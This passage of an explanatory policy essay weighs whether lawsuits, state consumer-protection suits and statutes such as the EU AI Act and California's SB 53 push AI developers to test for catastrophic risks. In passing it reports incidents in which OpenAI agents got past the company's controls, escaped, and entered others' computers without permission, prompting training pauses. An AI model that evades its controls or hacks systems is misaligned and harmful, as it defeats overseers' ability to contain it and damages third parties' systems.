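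But this is not a tort claim, and a private plaintiff cannot win damages under that law. LASST wants an order barring OpenAI's agents from entering other people's computers without permission and requiring the company to change practices that LASST considers unsafe. Such an order would affect testing more directly than a payment. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". As of November 2026, no one appears to have brought a tort claim over the breach.

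OpenAI did slow down, but it gave reasons other than liability. Axios reported in August that the company had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. In late September it paused training again after further incidents in which agents got past its controls, and the Associated Press reported that it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards. Sam Altman wrote that the world deserved confidence that American companies would act responsibly as progress sped up. Anthropic also paused training in riskier environments that summer, and described the pause as part of improving its alignment and security work.

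None of them mentioned legal claims. That omission is also weak evidence, and by then OpenAI faced questions from Congress as well. But the first pause came weeks before LASST sued, and a company whose agents have just escaped has reason to stop and check its controls even without legal pressure. The pauses are better evidence that visible accidents change what developers do, as the worms of 2001 did at Microsoft.

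### Nine states against OpenAI

State governments have become more threatening plaintiffs than private parties. Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026 and is also seeking to hold Altman personally liable. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight more suits, each in their own state's courts. The eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Private plaintiffs filed four more suits in San Francisco the same day.

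The states mainly allege deception. They say OpenAI told parents and other customers that ChatGPT was safe and trustworthy while the chatbot was encouraging delusions, helping with violence and giving dangerous medical advice. They also say the company hurried from one model to the next with too little testing. The complaints cite the Hugging Face breach as well. Iowa's suit has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, which is the closest any of the suits comes to the testing that frontier developers do for catastrophic risks.

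State consumer protection claims avoid most of the rules that protected software makers. A state can usually seek penalties without proving that a particular design flaw injured a particular person, and OpenAI's terms of use do not bind the state. Whether ChatGPT is a product matters less, because a company can also mislead people about a service. Many of the allegations against OpenAI resemble those that Meta settled with states in August.

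But a company can reduce its exposure to a deception claim either by testing more, so that its statements about safety are true, or by saying less about safety, which is cheaper. A settlement with the states could require OpenAI to run tests, as federal orders after data breaches have required of other companies. As of November 2026, no court had ruled on whether the claims are sound.

### Laws that require the tests

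Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with up-to-date methods, try to make them misbehave, document the results and reduce any serious risks they find, whether or not anyone has been deceived or hurt. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a company that does not comply up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also test the models itself.

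A developer with $50 billion in annual sales would face a maximum fine of $1.5 billion, so even a 1 percent chance of paying it is an expected cost of $15 million. By comparison, the developer in the earlier example, whose model caused $100 million of bodily injury, expected to pay its victims $9 million, and only if the injury happened. A fine for skipping tests also does not depend on a victim finding a lawyer, or on proof that the missing test would have prevented the harm. This makes fines particularly useful for catastrophes, where a lawsuit comes too late and the company cannot pay the damages.

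American states have moved in the same direction. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, requires large developers to publish their safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law lets each developer design its own tests. Illinois's SB 315 adds audits, so auditors check a developer's conduct before anyone is harmed.

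These statutes have weaknesses that tort law does not share. A regulator may lack the staff to understand a developer's results, and a company can satisfy a fixed list while ignoring a danger the list omits. A jury can consider any carelessness that caused an injury. The statutes may also strengthen lawsuits, because lawyers for injured people are likely to cite them as evidence of which risks a developer should have foreseen and which safeguards were reasonable, according to the Mondaq article. Even a testing requirement that exists only on paper could therefore make it easier to win a lawsuit over the tests a company skipped.

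Judging by the timing, statutes still seem the better explanation for testing that companies would otherwise drop. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the share-offering document, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will not slow down alone. A statute applies to the rivals as well, whereas a lawsuit against one developer changes the others' behaviour only if they expect to be sued next.

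### Will lawsuits do more from here?

In early October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make developers civilly and criminally liable for hacking by their agents. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions when it "knew, or had reason to know" that an agent could hack, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Hawley said companies would then have "every incentive to keep their products safe".

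Under the "had reason to know" wording in the senators' bill, a developer that chose not to test its agents for hacking skills could still be liable, because hacking by earlier agents had given it reason to suspect the danger. If only actual knowledge counted, as in the Solarium Commission's proposal for software flaws, the developer could protect itself by not testing. The bill would therefore remove part of the incentive to remain ignorant that worries Ramakrishnan, though only for hacking.

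Its prospects are poor. Hawley is at odds with much of his party and with the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). A separate group of senators is negotiating a bill that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable care and send in government auditors. It would also block some state laws on AI risks. The Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) gives the bill little chance of passing because President Trump has said that existing powers are enough. On 7 October a House Democrat published a draft bill to make suing AI developers easier, according to Grande's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (2026).

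Courts could still change AI developers' liability without Congress. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred developers from arguing in their defense that the AI acted on its own.

The claim that tort law will not shape testing for catastrophic risks is the least well supported of the three. It rests on the software record, on the remaining legal obstacles to claims over financial losses and misuse by strangers, and on companies' inability to pay for a disaster whose damages exceed their assets. These are good reasons to expect tort law to have little effect, but the lawsuits are recent, and no jury has yet considered whether a frontier developer tested its model carefully enough. At the pace of the Edwards and Toyota cases, the Raine family's case would reach a verdict between 2029 and 2031.
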